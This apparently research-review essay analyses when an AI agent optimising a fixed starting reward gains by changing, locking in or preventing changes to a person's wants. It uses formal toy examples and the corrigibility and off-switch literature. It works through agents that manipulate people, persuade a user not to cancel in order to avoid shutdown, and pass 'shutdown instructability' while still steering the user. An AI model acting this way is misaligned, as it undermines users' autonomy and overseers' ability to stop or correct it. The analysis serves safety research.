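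Updating the score after the change would not help Charlie either. Once he wants three units, he scores drinking three highest, but he drinks three only if he aims for four. Carroll and colleagues list raising his target to four as the best policy for an agent whose score is fixed at those wants. Each time the score was updated to match what he wants, the agent would have a reason to raise his target again, until he reached the highest target in the model.

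Real people often fall short of what they set out to do, though not always by exactly one unit. An agent that can predict the shortfall can make up for it by getting them to aim higher. Whether the agent gains depends on how reliably the higher aim changes what they do.

### The player who might come to like onions

The agents that help Nadia and Charlie gain by creating a want. In the cooking game, the robot gains by preventing one. Carroll and colleagues let θ be a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how the player's enjoyment divides between two jobs, putting onions into pots and delivering finished soups. The player's reward for a step is

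R_θ = change in the team's score + θ (if the player delivers an onion to a pot) + (1 − θ) (if the player delivers a plate of soup)

A finished soup earns the team 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. A player with θ = 0 enjoys only the deliveries, and one with θ = 1 enjoys only the onions.

After the player delivers an onion, the new θ is (1 + θ)/2, halfway from its old value to 1. After a plate, it is θ/2, halfway to 0. A player who starts at 0 and delivers three onions in a row moves to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. Delivering a plate next would lower θ to 7/16, so the player's taste for onions would weaken but not disappear.

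Carroll and colleagues describe a player with θ = 0 who wanders into the far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing of interest and turns back. An onion lies on the way. Dropping it into a pot would take almost no effort and would help the team, but it would also move θ to 1/2, and the player would then deliver fewer soups. Each delivery the player gives up lowers the robot's score by 1 point, because that score still uses θ = 0. The robot therefore has reason to block the player.

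With real-time reward, the robot would instead push the player toward onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can collect up to 3 points of enjoyment per soup, while one who loves deliveries can collect only 1. The robot could therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions.

In this thought experiment, Carroll and colleagues took an existing kitchen layout, imagined a second supply of onions in place of the tomatoes, and reasoned about what a robot would do, without running the experiment. Their numbers support the claim that a taste for onions lowers the robot's score, but whether blocking is the best policy depends on quantities they don't specify.

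Each lost soup lowers the robot's score by 25 points, as much as the bonuses for 25 deliveries by the player would add. If blocking the player from the onion loses the team one soup, it raises the robot's score only if it preserves more than 25 deliveries that the player would otherwise have given up. That is unlikely in a short game. If the team finishes as many soups without the onion, and the robot loses no useful time by blocking, preserving one delivery is enough. Carroll and colleagues say that the robot would block the player even where the onion would raise the score, but this holds only when the gain in score is small compared with the bonuses at stake. A simulation with a fixed game length could settle this, since the transition rule for θ is already written down.

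### Parents who shape a child's tastes

Economists have studied a similar calculation in families. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model parents who care about what their children will do but judge it by their own tastes. They call this assumption "imperfect empathy". If a parent has tastes i and the child grows up with tastes j, the child makes the choice xʲ that is best by the child's tastes, and the parent values the result at

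Vⁱʲ = uⁱ(xʲ)

Here uⁱ is the parent's own utility function. A child with the parent's tastes chooses exactly what the parent would have chosen, so the parent values that choice more than the choice of a child with different tastes. The parent therefore gains by passing on those tastes, even without caring about tastes as such, and the gain comes entirely from what the child then does. The same is true for an agent with the starting-reward objective.

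Influence has a price in this model too. Parents spend effort on it, and if the effort fails, the child picks up the tastes of someone chosen at random from the population. Let q be the share of the population that has the parent's tastes, and let ΔV be the difference in value to the parent between a child who shares those tastes and one who doesn't. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give the best level of effort, when its cost rises with its square, as

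effort = (1 − q) ΔV

Parents try harder to shape a child's tastes the more they dislike the alternative, and less hard if the child would probably acquire the tastes they want anyway. Similarly, if Nadia were likely to become driven without help, the agent would gain less by giving up a week to make her driven.

The parallel does not extend to which tastes are worth instilling. In the 2001 model, the parent always wants the child to share the parent's tastes. If the same held for an agent with the starting-reward objective, it would always do best to keep the person's wants unchanged. That is true of the player in the kitchen, but the agents that help Nadia and Charlie do better by changing what they want. The cases differ because the child in the model always makes the best choice by the child's own tastes, whereas Nadia, with her starting wants, finishes fewer chapters than she could, and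 Charlie drinks less than he wants to. If Charlie drank exactly what he aimed for, a target of two would already give the agent the highest score, and the agent would have no reason to raise the target.

This suggests checking, in a real system, how well the person does by their own starting reward function when left alone. If they already do about as well as they could, the agent has little to gain by changing what they want, though it may still gain by keeping them from changing. The further they fall short, the more room there is for the kind of influence that Nadia and Charlie face. Bisin and Verdier note that the preference for a copy need not hold if a person's options depend on their tastes, or if people's choices affect one another, and they set such cases aside. When an agent and a person work together, their choices often do affect one another.

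Some later models come closer to Charlie's case. Bisin and Verdier's 2023 review describes parents who "overshoot" by trying to give their child a more extreme trait than their own. In one of these models, they do so because they expect the child's peers to pull the child back towards the average. Charlie's agent also aims past the result it wants, but it does so to correct for the gap between Charlie's target and his behaviour.

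The child in the 2001 model also begins without defined preferences, so a parent who instils some does not displace any. Nadia already has wants when the agent starts work, and the agent replaces them in order to serve the original ones. A real parent also usually gives some weight to how the child feels about the result. *Parenting with Style* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2017) models parents who combine paternalism with ordinary altruism, and who can either shape a child's preferences or restrict the child's choices. The robot in the kitchen does both at once, because it keeps a taste from forming by restricting what the player can do. But the starting-reward objective has no counterpart to the altruism. A parent with both motives would count the later Charlie's −5 a step as a reason to leave him alone, while an agent scored only by his starting reward function gives it no weight.

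## Calculating when it pays to keep the person from interfering

What Nadia wants matters to her agent because she writes the chapters. What a person wants can matter just as much when they do none of the work but can stop it. The agent then has nothing to gain from making them more productive, but it may benefit from making sure they never change their mind.

### Nadia can cancel

Suppose the agent now writes the book itself. Each week it writes, it has a 50% chance of finishing a chapter, and Nadia's starting reward function still gives 1 for each chapter. At the end of each week, there is a 10% chance that she stops wanting the book and cancels the project for good. The agent's only alternative to writing is to spend a week making her desire for the book permanent. It writes nothing that week, but she doesn't cancel then or later.

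If the agent leaves her free to change her mind, the project survives into the second week with probability 0.9, into the third with probability 0.81, and so on. Over ten weeks the agent can expect

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.26 chapters.

If the agent spends the first week changing her desire, it can expect 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Waiting a week lowers the total to 4.1, so the agent does best to persuade her at once. Some of the extra chapters come after she would have lost interest, but they still count in full.

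| Weeks | Leave her free | Make her desire permanent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.0 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 4.5 | 1.24 |
| 52 | 4.98 | 25.5 | 20.5 |

The agent can expect more chapters by persuading Nadia if the task lasts six weeks or more. The advantage is much larger over a year, because if Nadia is free to cancel, she keeps the project going for only ten weeks on average, assuming nothing else ends it. In that case, the agent can't expect more than 5 chapters, however long the task is.

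The result holds even if Nadia is unlikely to cancel in any given week and the agent often fails to persuade her. Over ten weeks, persuasion raises the agent's expected score if her weekly chance of cancelling is above about 2.4%. If that chance is 10%, spending a week on an attempt that might fail still raises the expected score, provided the attempt has more than about a 29% chance of success.

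Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in," meaning that the agent keeps a person's wants from changing when they otherwise would have. They add that periodically retraining the reward model may not undo it, because the person may express the same preference again. If the developers asked Nadia in week six whether she still wanted the book, she would sincerely say yes.

### Overriding her or persuading her

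The agent could also keep the project going by ignoring her. If it can carry on writing after she cancels without lowering its score, it can expect the full 5 chapters. Persuading her would then waste a week, and the agent would have no reason to care what she comes to want.

Nadia would presumably object to that. Suppose her starting reward function deducts c chapters, once and at the outset, if the agent arranges to ignore her cancellation. Ignoring her now scores 5 − c, persuading her 4.5 and leaving her free 3.26. Any charge above 0.5 makes persuasion the best policy. (If the charge falls only when she has cancelled and the agent carries on regardless, the threshold rises to about 0.84, because she may never cancel.)

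If the agent couldn't persuade her, a penalty of 1.75 for ignoring her would be enough to make it leave her free. Since it can, no penalty for ignoring her is enough unless the score also subtracts more than 1.24 for persuading her. Both figures grow with the horizon. Banning the agent from ignoring her has the same effect as an unlimited penalty. Over ten weeks, the ban makes the agent switch from overriding her decision to shaping it. Over five weeks or fewer, the ban works as its designers intended, because persuading her wouldn't raise the agent's score.

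The same difficulty arises if chapters finished after a cancellation count for nothing, on the grounds that the original Nadia wanted the book only for as long as she went on wanting it. The agent then gains nothing by ignoring her cancellation. But chapters finished while she still wants the book count as before, so persuading her still scores 4.5 against 3.26, and the agent still has a reason to prevent her from deciding to cancel.

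An agent that persuades Nadia never disobeys her, so a record of its obedience would look perfect. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what more a person needs in order to stay in charge. Their example is a chatbot whose developers train it to keep people talking. The user controls it only if it stops when told to and doesn't improperly influence whether the user tells it to. They turn this into a condition called "shutdown instructability", which requires that:

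- the agent shuts down whenever the human asks;
- the agent ensures that the human is "vigilant", meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them in expectation;
- shutting the agent down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level, so that the agent can't escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting this condition benefits the human on average. But the definition depends on a measure of what is good for the human, and someone has to choose that measure when the human's wants change. If the measure is R_θ0, another chapter is never worse than none, so vigilance never requires Nadia to cancel. The agent that made her desire permanent then meets every requirement. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows influence on a person's mood or preferences, provided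 that letting the agent continue does more good than harm overall.

### The general argument about shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the general form of this incentive. An agent that maximises some function U will usually achieve more of U if it goes on maximising U, so it has reason to keep its programmers from switching it off or giving it a different goal, for example by manipulating them. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive.

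They study the problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the score is the programmers' first attempt at stating their own goals. If they press it, the agent receives a fixed reward for shutting down, which can be written c_high. Now consider an act that costs the agent χ under the ordinary score but raises the probability of an unpressed button by δ. The agent prefers this act to its default if c_high is below

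ζ = v − pχ/δ

where v is the score from the manipulative act when nobody presses the button, and p is the probability of an unpressed button under the default act.

The formula fits a simpler version of Nadia's project, in which she decides only once, at the end of the first week, and has a 40% chance of cancelling. A cancelled book scores c_high whatever the agent has written. Then v is 4.5, χ is the half chapter lost to persuasion, p is 0.6 and δ is 0.4, so ζ is 3.75. If c_high is less than 3.75 chapters, the agent gains by making sure that she doesn't cancel.

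The agent's compensation for a cancellation can also be too high. If it exceeds the score the agent expects from the book, the agent gains by talking Nadia out of the project, as long as it loses little score in doing so. Soares and colleagues examine "utility indifference", which sets the compensation equal to the score the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent then won't give up any score to change the probability of a press. But it can raise the compensation by arranging for a press whenever things go badly. In their example, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. An agent that ensures a press on tails expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads, which sets the compensation at 10 as well.

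*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the agent the goal of being switched off. The paper concedes that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem Soares and colleagues had identified, but argues that this is not so serious. For instance, an agent that could reach its own off-button would press it instead of manipulating people.

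Soares and colleagues also consider and reject adding penalties for deception and manipulation. The agent would still have a reason to prevent interference, and the penalties would give it a reason to look for means that their definitions don't cover. Nadia's agent wouldn't need to look, because persuasion is already its next best option.

Later papers describe the incentive to avoid shutdown more precisely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proposition that an optimal agent will not switch itself off at any point where continuing has the higher expected value. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, analyses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to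 happen when the button stays unpressed. Five of the theorem's six assumptions are familiar principles of choice, such as transitivity. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Nadia's agent fits this last assumption unless her starting reward function penalises persuasion itself.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis that draws on Thornley's theorems, notes that agents may try to influence the button even when they must give something up to do so, and that patience can strengthen their incentive. Going from five weeks to six strengthens it for Nadia's agent.

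Thorstad accepts Thornley's principles of choice for the sake of argument but doubts that the general argument for shutdown resistance works without further premises. Staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals but not all of them together, since the others might include respect for what people prefer. This is a fair objection to any claim about agents in general. But an agent with the starting-reward objective has only the goals in R_θ0, so an evaluator can check whether R_θ0 gives any weight to Nadia's freedom to stop.

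Thorstad also separates what an agent prefers outright from what it prefers once someone makes a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. The rule that discounts chapters finished after a cancellation gives Nadia's agent this kind of conditional preference. It makes the agent willing to stop when asked, but doesn't make it willing to let anyone ask.

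### When uncertainty gives a reason to defer

An agent that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The act is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U. The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility but has only a probability distribution over U.

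If U is 4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the act exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the human stops the robot when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

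The advantage disappears when the robot is certain. If it knows that U is 4, acting at once is worth 4, and waiting is worth 4 only if the human never makes a mistake. A 10% chance that the human wrongly switches it off lowers the value of waiting to 3.6. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the advantage of waiting over the better alternative as

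Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with the act's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human sometimes errs, the first term goes to zero as σ² does, leaving only the expected loss from being overruled.

An agent with the starting-reward objective is in the same position as the certain robot if its developers have recorded R_θ0 exactly. Nadia makes no mistake when she cancels a book she no longer wants. But by her original reward function, she is stopping work worth half a chapter a week, and the agent's calculation treats this the same as an error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limits of deference with a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. An agent certain of a fixed score has the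 same kind of reason to bypass an adult who has changed their mind.

Making the agent uncertain about R_θ0 helps only if Nadia's later decisions are evidence about what she wanted at the start. In the off-switch game, the human's decisions are always evidence of this because U doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human's choice were random and independent of U, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. Nadia has a 10% chance of losing interest, and whether she does is random in the same way, so it carries no information about what she originally wanted.

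A real cancellation would usually be ambiguous, because Nadia may have changed or she may never have wanted this book and only now realised it. Suppose a chapter she never wanted counts as −1. When she cancels, stopping is the better choice only if the agent thinks it more likely than not that she never wanted the book. An agent built to assume that wants never change would treat every cancellation as evidence of what she had wanted all along, so it might well stop. A more accurate model of how people change can therefore weaken the agent's reason to defer.

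Later papers on the game stress that the robot's willingness to be shut down depends heavily on its beliefs. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is bounded, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. Uncertainty alone is not enough, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot less confident than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human. None of the robot's three options in their game changes what the human wants, so their result does not show that a robot would refrain from persuading the human to want something else.

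### Agents that expect a new objective

In the calculations so far, the agent's objective has stayed the same. Developers might instead update it as Nadia changes. Her later wants would then also affect the outcome by changing what the agent does.

Everitt and colleagues explore such updates in their grid of rocks and diamonds. In one version, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees that it will later act on the corrected one, avoids the user and collects rocks, because by its current function a visit would only make it pursue the wrong task later. They show that such an agent's only reason to influence its later reward function is to preserve the present one. This holds when the reward function does not directly affect the world, carries no information about how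 the world will develop, and gives reward that depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is then in force.

The same numbers apply if Nadia can't cancel the project herself, but the developers copy her current wants into the agent at the end of each week and the agent gives up the book for good once she no longer wants it. The work still has a 10% chance of ending each week, so an agent that foresees the updates again compares 3.26 chapters with 4.5. It does best to make her desire for the book permanent, because her wants will determine what its later self does.

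Everitt and colleagues' other agent plans as though it will control all its own later actions. It expects to finish 5 chapters if it writes and 4.5 if it persuades Nadia first, so it writes. On average it will finish only 3.26, but its mistaken forecast removes its reason to persuade her. But such an agent also does nothing to protect its objective from accidental changes.

The kind of agent developers get may depend on the training method. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may naturally take future changes of objective into account. Q-learning, which values an action assuming the best available action will follow, may naturally ignore them.

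Having the agent ignore updates to its objective protects Nadia only while her wants affect the outcome through that objective alone. If she can withdraw the manuscript herself, the agent still foresees that she may do so, and it compares 3.26 with 4.5 again.

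## Telling a change used as a means from a by-product

When the agent makes Nadia driven, or makes her desire for the book permanent, it gains chapters through the change. An agent can also change a person without gaining anything from the change itself, as when a builder who works at night makes the neighbours irritable without wanting to. To prevent the first kind of influence, a designer can try to stop the agent from gaining through the person's wants. That doesn't help when the change is a by-product, because the agent still has the same reason to do whatever is changing the person.

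### Comparing the agent with no agent

The influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues define covers both cases. They start from an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The person's wants may still change under this policy, and the probabilities of the different courses they might take make up what the paper calls the "natural reward evolution". A policy π influences the person if it alters those probabilities:

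P(θ0, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. Suppose Nadia's starting reward function deducts exactly 3.1 chapters for pressing her. Pressing her and leaving her alone then tie for best, at 5 over ten weeks. There is no influence incentive, because one of the best policies leaves her as she is.

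Keeping a person's wants the same can also count as influence. If Nadia might have lost interest in the book without the agent, an agent that makes her desire for it permanent has changed how her wants develop, even though she wants the same thing at the end as at the start.

Two details of the definition affect what counts as influence. The sequence of wants ends at θ_H−1, which describes the person going into the last step, so a change caused by the agent's last act doesn't count. Yet Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait as influence that can be optimal with a horizon of one step, which makes sense only if the sequence runs one step further. Someone also has to decide what inaction is, since a recommender always has to show something. In the clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the reader would otherwise have used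 a rival site full of clickbait, the same recommender might not count as influencing them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate how broad their definition is by imagining an objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random. What people want has no effect on the score, but in some environments random acts will change what people want, so every optimal policy influences them. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. It is not an instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains nothing by controlling what anyone wants.

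Carroll and colleagues chose the broad definition out of caution. If the optimisation succeeds, the person changes, whether the change was a means for the agent or a by-product. Some other researchers aim only to remove an agent's direct reasons to influence people, assuming that accidental effects are usually milder than deliberate ones. Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors formalised that assumption as "stability", but Carroll and colleagues point out that the simulated recommender in Farquhar's own paper violates it. This is a good reason to begin with the broad definition. However, an evaluator also needs to know why the agent changes the person, because the choice of remedy depends on it, and the broad definition does not show this.

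### Holding the person's wants fixed

A practical way to tell whether the change is a means or a by-product is to keep every action in the agent's best policy, give the person the wants they would have had if the agent had done nothing, and recompute the score.

Over ten weeks, pressing Nadia in the first week scores 8.1, and leaving her alone scores 5. If the same week of pressure didn't make her driven, she would finish nothing that week and an expected 0.5 of a chapter in each of the other nine, for a score of 4.5. Without the change in her wants, pressing her is worse than leaving her alone, so the agent presses her only because doing so changes what she wants, and the change is a means to the higher score.

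This is the comparison that Everitt and colleagues use to define an instrumental control incentive, with the person's wants as the variable and inaction as the alternative decision. They note that it measures what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a "natural indirect effect", the part of an act's effect that passes through one particular variable. Their definition asks only whether the score differs. An evaluator can learn more by looking at how it differs:

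- If the score stays the same, the change is a by-product.
- If the score rises, the change costs the agent something, and the agent accepts that cost for some other gain.
- If the score falls but still beats the best policy that doesn't influence the person, the change is a bonus. The agent would act the same way without it.
- If the score falls to the level of that policy or below, the agent needs the change to make its acts worthwhile.

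In a variation on Nadia's case, the agent spends the first week helping her plan the book. Having a plan and being driven each add 0.2 to her weekly chance of finishing a chapter. The excitement of planning also makes her driven, so the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the total is again 8.1 chapters. If her wants were held fixed, the total would be 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, which is still better than 5. The agent gains 1.8 chapters from the change in her wants, but it would help her plan the book even without that gain. If a designer removed the gain, the agent would therefore act the same way, and Nadia would still become driven.

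The test also works when the agent prevents a change. In the version where Nadia can cancel, making her desire permanent scores 4.5 over ten weeks. If the agent spends the week on persuasion but she keeps her usual 10% weekly chance of losing interest, the total falls to about 2.76. Leaving her free scores 3.26, so persuasion scores higher only because of its effect on her desire.

To run the test, the evaluator must be able to hold the person's wants fixed while the rest of the world changes, and a DR-MDP doesn't always specify how. Its transition rule gives the next state and the next wants together, without specifying whether one causes the other. When Charlie's agent raises his target for drinking water from two units to three, his intake rises from one to two in the same step. Suppose an evaluator holds his target at two. If his intake still rises, the score is unchanged and the change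 in his target looks like a by-product. If his intake depends on his target, it stays at one, and the score over ten steps falls from −1 to −10, the same as under inaction. Both readings fit the transition probabilities, but according to the example's description, Charlie's intake follows his target, so the higher target is a means.

### Bob, the clickbait reader and Derek

An agent scored by Bob's original reward function leaves him alone, so there is no influence to classify. But Carroll and colleagues also consider a Bob who already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent starts work, and who scores exposure to them at 100. A parallel example, described below, has the same numbers and gives −100 for doing nothing. If the agent does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state. The agent therefore shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him a believer. If there is a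 small chance that he stops believing on his own, the agent's best policy is to make him a believer again, whatever he wants by then.

The test shows that Bob's continued belief is a by-product, although "pulling him back" sounds like a purpose. The agent's ten exposures score 1,000 whether Bob keeps believing or his beliefs return to normal, because the reward function he had at the start, when he was a believer, scores each exposure directly.

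This is a case of reward lock-in, a term Carroll and colleagues adapt from "value lock-in". Writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill use "value lock-in" to describe a whole society's values becoming fixed, possibly by advanced AI, while reward lock-in concerns only one person. Bob is locked in, and so is Nadia in the version where she can cancel, but only Nadia's agent gains from it. A designer could stop her agent from locking her in by making her later wants irrelevant to its score. This wouldn't stop Bob's agent, because his later wants already don't affect its score.

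In the twin example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes nudges as much as the original Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and energised Diana likes them as much as the converted Bob likes the theories. The two examples have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions. If Diana starts out energised, the trainer keeps nudging her, and her continued energy is a by-product, just as Bob's belief is. Many readers will approve of one outcome but not the other, and Carroll and colleagues use the two examples to argue that the mathematics alone may not determine which behaviour is right. The test has the same limit, because it can show what the agent gains from a change but not whether the change is good for the person.

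In the clickbait example, the reader comes to distrust a recommender that shows clickbait. An agent scored by the reader's original reward function shows clickbait at every step, because that function gives each clickbait item a higher score than ordinary news. The reader's distrust doesn't affect the score, so holding trust constant wouldn't change it, and the lost trust is a by-product. On a real site, however, disillusioned readers might leave. Their distrust would then lower the agent's score, and holding trust constant would raise it.

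The paper adapts another example, Writer's Curse, from page 157 of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. His original reward function still ranks the poet's life higher, so the best policy under that function is to encourage him at every step, even though he scores −10 a step under his later one.

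Derek's state and wants change together, so we again have to use the story to tell whether the change in his wants is a means or a by-product. He comes to hate poetry because he has become a poet. If he lived the same life without hating poetry, the original Derek would score that life just as highly. The aversion is therefore a by-product, and perhaps makes the agent's task harder, since it has to keep encouraging him. But the agent first has to motivate him, and θ is supposed to include emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates outcomes. The model has only two values for θ, ambitious and unhappy. Suppose an evaluator adds a third, for a Derek who feels ready to start. Without that change he would never start writing, and the agent would gain nothing. With the third value included, the agent changes θ twice, first as a means and then as a by-product.

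| Case | Best policy | Score with the change | Score with wants held fixed | Score if left alone | The change is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia writes, ten weeks | Press her in week one | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5 | A means |
| Nadia can cancel, ten weeks | Make her desire permanent | 4.5 | 2.76 | 3.26 | A means |
| Charlie, ten steps | Raise his target to three | −1 | −10 | −10 | A means |
| Bob starts as a believer, ten steps | Show him conspiracy theories | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | A by-product |
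| Clickbait reader | Show clickbait | Not specified | Unchanged | Lower | A by-product |
| Derek's aversion to poetry | Encourage him to be a poet | Not specified | Unchanged | Lower | A by-product |

In every row, the best policy changes the course of the person's wants, so the broad definition finds an influence incentive in all six.

### Towards the starting wants or away from them

The direction of a change is separate from whether the change is useful to the agent. In Carroll and colleagues' rough working definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence someone "towards" a particular θ if that θ is the most likely final one under a best policy but not under inaction. By this definition, Nadia's agent influences her towards being driven, and so away from her starting wants, while the believing Bob's agent influences him back towards his.

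Influence away from θ0 is more surprising than lock-in, since the agent is working for θ0. Carroll and colleagues explain that the outcomes θ0 scores highest may happen to come with different wants, or may even require them. In the first case the change is a by-product, as when Derek gets the life he originally wanted and hates it. In the second it is a means, as when Nadia has to become driven in order to finish eight chapters. Lock-in can also be a by-product, as in Bob's case, or a means, as in the version of Nadia's case where she can cancel.

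The working definition misses some influence because it considers only the most likely outcome. When Nadia can cancel and the project lasts six weeks, the agent does best to make her desire for the book permanent. Otherwise, she would still want the book after six weeks with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Wanting the book is then the most likely outcome with or without the agent, so by this definition the agent doesn't influence her towards it. The broad definition does count the persuasion, because the agent has removed the 47% chance that she would stop wanting the book.

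The paper's table of best policies appears to contain a mistake, which affects anyone using it to check other starting wants. One row covers the starting-reward objective and another covers "privileged reward", under which the designer scores every step by a single chosen reward function. If the chosen function is the one the person starts with, the two objectives are identical and the rows should agree. They agree for Bob and Diana. For the other examples, the starting-reward row gives one policy as best for every θ0. It has the agent encourage Derek even if he hates poetry from the start, show clickbait to a reader who is already disillusioned, and set a target of three for Charlie even if he already aims for three or four. For these same cases, the privileged-reward row gives inaction for Derek, news for the reader and a target of four for Charlie.

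A tie between policies can't explain this discrepancy, because the table always handles ties the same way, by showing the least desirable of the policies tied for best. The most likely explanation is that "for every θ0" should mean "whatever the person comes to want later". The verdicts above don't depend on the discrepancy, since they use starting wants for which the two rows agree. For other starting wants, the privileged-reward row is safer to follow.

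### What the agent intends

People often say that an agent intends to change what someone wants when it uses that change as a means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention more precisely. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would accept some other act just as readily, provided that act was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

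The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. Let Y be a set of variables, let W be the circumstances in which the agent brings about their values, and let U be the total score. The agent intends those values if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y set, in W, to its values under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would be enough. The last requirement keeps side effects out of the set.

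In Nadia's case, π is to press her, which scores 8.1, while leaving her alone normally scores 5. If she were guaranteed to become driven after the first week without any pressure, leaving her alone would score 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6, which is more than 8.1, so the agent intends her to become driven. If the believing Bob were guaranteed to stay a believer, leaving him alone would still score −1,000 over ten steps, so the agent doesn't intend his belief. Derek's agent doesn't intend his aversion either, because it scores no higher if he is averse but not a poet.

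The definition of intention adds the change to the alternative policy, whereas the earlier test removes it from the agent's policy by holding wants fixed. The two can give different results. When the agent helps Nadia plan her book, it would do so even if she didn't become driven, but leaving her alone becomes as good as planning only if she is guaranteed both the plan and the drive. Each adds 0.2 to her weekly chance in that version, so either one alone brings the total to 6.8 and both bring it to 8.6. The agent therefore intends both. Ward and colleagues describe a similar mixture of motives in a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes.

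Intention also differs from an instrumental control incentive. According to Ward and colleagues, intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the control incentive concerns whether controlling the variable would make a difference. With two weeks left, the agent has a control incentive on Nadia's wants but does best to leave her alone. An evaluator who finds only the control incentive can't yet conclude that the agent is trying to do anything.

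The circumstances W serve to exclude lucky outcomes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that seeks watch-time and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender benefits from the watch-time recorded while the user sleeps but doesn't intend it, because it would have gained that time whatever it showed. Similarly, if Nadia would have finished a chapter whatever her agent did, the agent doesn't intend for her to finish it.

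Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a standard philosophical example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an agent might learn that certain messages in the first week lead to more chapters later, without representing Nadia's wants at all. An evaluator's causal diagram would then show her wants as a means, but the agent wouldn't intend to change them in this sense.

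Ward and colleagues give a behavioural definition for cases where nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs. Under this definition, the agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy once an outcome is guaranteed, and that chooses a policy over the alternative only when it scores strictly higher.

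A by-product can still be the agent's responsibility, or its designer's. Ward and colleagues capture only "direct" intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. The law also recognizes indirect intent, which they note covers side effects that the person knows are almost certain. Hal Ashton, a computer scientist who set out what a definition of intent for algorithms should include, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber doesn't need the passengers to die, but indirectly intends their deaths. If Derek's assistant can predict that he will hate being a poet, his aversion counts as indirectly intended too. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, suggests other ways to attribute intention to a system, such as looking at what its designers intended or, as courts do in negligence cases, at what effects they could have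 foreseen.

### From influence to manipulation

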